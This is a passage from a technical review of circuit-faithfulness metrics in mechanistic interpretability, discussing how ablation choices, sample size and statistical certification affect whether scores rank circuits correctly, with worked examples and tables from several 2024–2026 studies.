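A better circuit has a higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) or a lower CMD (circuit–model distance). A faithfulness score of 120% improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well, and CMD for explaining all of the model's behaviour on the task, including undesirable behaviour.

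CMD can penalize search methods that rank components by the absolute size of their effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that when such a method correctly identifies harmful components, it includes them in the circuit, which lowers f and makes the CMD worse.

Both measures also give most of their weight to very large circuits. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the range of k, although they are the ones a person could hope to understand. Elimadi's area under the curve was 0.87 for ordinary training and 0.60 for adversarial training. On a linear scale, a curve that reached 95% with 6% of the edges and stayed there would have an area of at least 0.89, which suggests that Elimadi used a scale that gives small circuits much more weight.

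Even if a circuit reaches a threshold, larger circuits can fall below it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván give the example of a model in which one node does the task alone and two others always output +1 and −1. The first node by itself gets a perfect score. Adding only the +1 node makes the answer wrong, and adding the −1 node as well cancels the error. In the agreement experiment, the error on one prompt was 27% with 31 edges but about 8,000% with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest reporting, for each size, the worst score at that size or any larger one.

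### When a looser test is legitimate

Whether a generous test inflates a score depends on what the researcher claims the score shows. The arithmetic study could reasonably leave attention and the early layers intact if it claimed only that the chosen neurons are enough when those parts work normally. But it presents the score as a test of whether the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for arithmetic. Keeping a set of neurons cannot show that they are necessary, and with this floor, the score may include work done by other parts.

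A higher score does not always mean that the test was less strict. Ablating edges raised the IOI circuit's score, but it was the right test for a hypothesis about edges, and it showed an overshoot that the published 87% did not.

A good way to detect inflation is to run the same test on a circuit that should fail. Random heads scored 88% on Buginese, which suggests that the test hardly separates good circuits from bad ones. Testing an empty circuit would have been a similar check in the arithmetic study.

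Researchers can inflate a score by reporting only the highest result from several versions of the test, even if each version is defensible. A test can ablate nodes or edges, replace activations with means or resampled values, and do this at all positions or only chosen ones. These three choices alone give eight scores for one circuit. Reporting only the highest would mislead readers, so researchers should fix the choices before seeing the results or publish all eight scores.

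Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend several complementary checks instead of a single score. In support, they cite Miller and colleagues as showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Miller and colleagues show that the ablation changes both the scores and the best circuit, but they do not report such a reversal. The checks are more useful if they include the raw scores of the full model, the floor and the circuit on each prompt, because readers can then recalculate the percentage with either formula and see which prompts the circuit gets wrong.

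## Whether a higher faithfulness score picks the better circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. A search algorithm keeps the edges that raise the score, and a researcher with several candidates usually publishes the one that scores highest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on pairs of equal-sized circuits. In many pairs, the circuit with the higher score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

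### Context distortion

When an experimenter ablates everything outside a circuit, the activations of the retained components change too, because the components recompute them from inputs that now include replacement values, which may be off-distribution. Geng and colleagues call this change context distortion. A circuit may therefore score well because its components are robust to the replacement values, not because they work as they do in the intact model.

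A variant of the earlier yes-or-no example shows how this can happen. One part of a model always outputs 4. Another outputs s, which is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". A later part adds the two outputs and subtracts 4, and the result is the log-odds of "yes", so the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 73%. Two candidate circuits each contain the later part and a different one of its two incoming edges.

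| Edge kept | Same answer as the model, resampling | KL from the model, resampling | KL from the model, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the part that outputs s | 100% | 0 | 1.21 |
| From the part that outputs 4 | 50% | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Resampling restores a missing 4, because the part that produces it outputs 4 on every prompt, but resampling cannot restore the right value of s. Zero ablation removes the 4, so the circuit that keeps s answers "no" every time, with high confidence. The other circuit has no information about the question and gives each answer a probability of 50%, but under zero ablation its output is closer to the model's than the first circuit's is.

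### Definition and design

Geng and colleagues give each circuit S a faithfulness score on validation prompts and a behaviour score on separate test prompts:

F_a(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model and S under ablation a)

Q(S) = share of answers on which S, under resample ablation, agrees with the model.

On the Greater-Than task, Q instead counts valid later years. Let B be the circuit in a pair with the higher Q, and W the other. The faithfulness score misranks the pair if

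Q(B) > Q(W) and F_a(W) > F_a(B).

The ablation a can be resample, mean or zero, but Q always uses resampling. In the example above, zero ablation misranks the two circuits.

The study covers four published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and one that predicts the letters of acronyms in GPT-2 small. It also uses ten models with known mechanisms from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of small transformers trained to carry out specified algorithms.

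Geng and colleagues edited these reference circuits at random to test the score without any search algorithm. They removed between one component and 75% of the circuit's components, and added the same number from outside the circuit. For each task they used 100 validation prompts and 100 test prompts, and they resampled activations from three other prompts each time.

The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked. The first figure in each cell compares the reference circuit with edited versions, and the second compares edited versions with each other.

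| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4.4 / 6.1 | 33.9 / 24.7 | 3.9 / 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 1.7 / 4.4 | 1.7 / 6.2 | 55.6 / 53.4 |
| Docstring | 8.7 / 5.6 | 14.0 / 12.7 | 29.3 / 18.6 |
| Acronym | 5.8 / 7.8 | 15.8 / 20.2 | 5.8 / 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two edited circuits by their score under zero ablation was no better than chance. In misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's under zero ablation, and 1.2 points lower under resampling.

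Zero ablation was not always the least reliable. On IOI, with KL divergence as the measure, it misranked the reference against an edited circuit in 3.9% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for mean ablation. With the logit difference, the order reversed, and the rates were 79% for zero ablation and 5% for mean ablation. A higher logit difference always counts as better in this study, so the reversal may have occurred because edited circuits scored higher after losing heads that suppress the correct name.

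### Circuits from search algorithms

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task: ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), its variant EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The table gives the results for the four published tasks.

| Method | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss of Q in misranked pairs, resample |
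|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The rates are higher under resampling than for the edited circuits, but the losses are small. Repeated runs of one method often give circuits of nearly equal quality, which would be hard to rank with any score. On Greater-Than, for example, the 30 EAP-IG circuits had an average Q of 99.7%.

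The replacement value can also change which search method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some gradient-based methods did well when activations were replaced with those from another input, but much worse under zero ablation.

### How many of the reversals matter

Many of the reversals under resampling are too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 test prompts and three resampled runs of each, Q moves in steps of a third of a point for a circuit that gives one answer per prompt. Among the edited versions of the four published circuits, the median loss in a misranked pair was 1 point, or three runs out of 300. If two equally good circuits differed on three independent runs, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time. Geng and colleagues nevertheless count every gap above a tiny numerical tolerance.

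Under resampling, selecting circuits by KL divergence seldom led to a much worse choice, although KL divergence was a poor guide to small differences. The higher-scoring circuit was worse by at least 5 points in 0.7% of pairs, both among edited circuits (333 of 50,535) and among circuits from search algorithms (36 of 5,316). Under zero ablation, the share among edited circuits was 21%.

### Do the two scores measure the same thing?

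Some reversals may arise because F compares whole probability distributions while Q compares only answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%.

| Circuit's probability for "Mary" | KL from the model | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.007 | No |
| 95% | 0.69 | Yes |

KL divergence ranks the first circuit higher and answer agreement ranks the second higher, but neither ranking is a mistake. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree near a decision boundary, but reply that this matters only if it leads to worse choices in practice. They also show that other scores have the same problem. For circuits from search algorithms, the misranking rate under resampling was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the difference in probability.

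This reply is only partly convincing, because none of the three scores measures answer agreement. A better control would measure answer agreement on the validation prompts as well, and count how often the order changed on the test prompts. That would show how many reversals come from the small number of prompts alone. Geng and colleagues do not report this control.

However, the mismatch cannot explain the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than. Both tests used the same circuits, KL measure and Q, so the rise must come from the replacement value.

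### Is resampling the right standard?

The rise shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. In the yes-or-no example, a researcher who wants a circuit that produces the behaviour from scratch must include the part that outputs 4, but resampling doesn't reveal that this part is needed. Miller and colleagues' argument that the ablation partly determines the task applies here too. If Q had used zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

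Geng and colleagues defend Q by observing that the known mechanisms in the ten benchmark models score between 97% and 100% on it, and that the published IOI circuit scores 99%. They also observe that Q generally falls as they replace more of a reference circuit.

The benchmark gives less independent support than it seems to. Gupta and colleagues trained its models by swapping in activations from other inputs and penalising any change in the answer when the swapped part lay outside the intended circuit. High scores under resampling are therefore partly a result of the training. Parts outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, like the 4 in the example, which zero ablation removes. In one of the 16 models they examined most closely, zeroing the median outside part changed the output 75% of the time, although in most of the others the median was 0%. They suggest that the intended circuits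 may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The link between Q and the mechanism is also weak on some tasks. In one benchmark model, replacing 75% of the reference circuit's edges lowered Q only from 97% to 90%. This may be partly because the reference circuits contain many dispensable edges. Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each node to match the benchmark's own test, which keeps whole nodes. This expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all outgoing edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 points.

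On Docstring, the published circuit matched the model on only 34% of answers, and circuits from Edge-SP averaged 37%. When both scores are this low, the higher one does not identify a good explanation. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and they limit their claim to behaviour. Within that limit, the study gives good evidence that a ranking under one ablation may not hold under another, but it does not establish that resampling gives the true ranking.

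### Restoring the intact signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search algorithms. Each pair had a loss of Q of at least 0.5 points and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the ablated edges, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the better circuit now had the higher score.

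They chose these edges in groups, each containing the ablated edges into one component. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A case counted as repaired if any selection corrected the order on both the validation and the test prompts.

This succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. At the smallest size, it succeeded in 60 cases, typically by restoring a single group of about 17 edges. Rankings can therefore depend on a few signals from outside the circuit, even when replacement values come from real prompts.

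The experiment is weaker evidence that restoration reveals the true order. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts, and one success counted as a repair. At the smallest size, if each attempt had a 9% chance of success, ten independent attempts would repair about 60% of cases. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would be to apply the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reversed. If it reversed nearly all of them too, the original repairs would show only that the rankings are fragile.

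The restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnostic test, not as a better faithfulness score.

### Certified interventional fidelity

The problem of small samples has a statistical solution. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a faithfulness score as an estimate of

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

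where X is a random input, I is a random intervention and Y is a score between 0 and 1. Before running the test, the researcher must specify how to draw both X and I. The distribution of I covers which components to alter, what to put in their place and how often to choose each alteration.

The method then gives a confidence sequence, an interval that the researcher updates after every run. At the 95% level, the probability that θ ever falls outside the interval is at most 5%. For an ordinary 95% confidence interval, this limit holds only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. If a researcher keeps checking the interval and stops when the result looks favourable, the error rate can be much higher.

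One version of the method works like a series of bets against each possible value m of the average. The imaginary capital starts at 1, and each run multiplies it by

1 + λ(Y − m),

where λ is a stake chosen before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rules out any m for which it does reach 20. When scores vary little, this takes far fewer runs than a bound that assumes the worst possible variation.

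A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They then weight each result by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by the probability with which they sampled it, so the estimate still applies to the original distribution. To choose the best of several circuits, they have to allow for the number of comparisons, for example by dividing the 5% error rate among them.

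Running two circuits on the same prompts and interventions gives an interval for the difference between their faithfulness scores. Doing this for the pairs in Geng and colleagues' study could show which one-point gaps were real. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit a search algorithm finds is stable under changes to the dataset.

Neither guarantee ensures that the chosen quantity is the right one to measure. Asiaee tested simplified versions of an image classifier by swapping internal values between two images and checking whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. Both estimates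 can be precise, but they measure agreement at different swap rates.

Asiaee's results for IOI show the same limit. Restoring the clean activations of three name mover heads in a corrupted run recovered an average of 96% of the logit difference. As with other denoising experiments, this does not show that the three heads can do the task alone. Asiaee also used 110 runs to certify a recovery of at least 90%, but the certificate covers only the average of scores clipped to between 0 and 1.

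Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but does not show that the metric captures the mechanism. In the yes-or-no example, a researcher with enough runs under zero ablation could certify, with any desired confidence, that the circuit without s has the lower KL divergence, even though that circuit has no information about the right answer.
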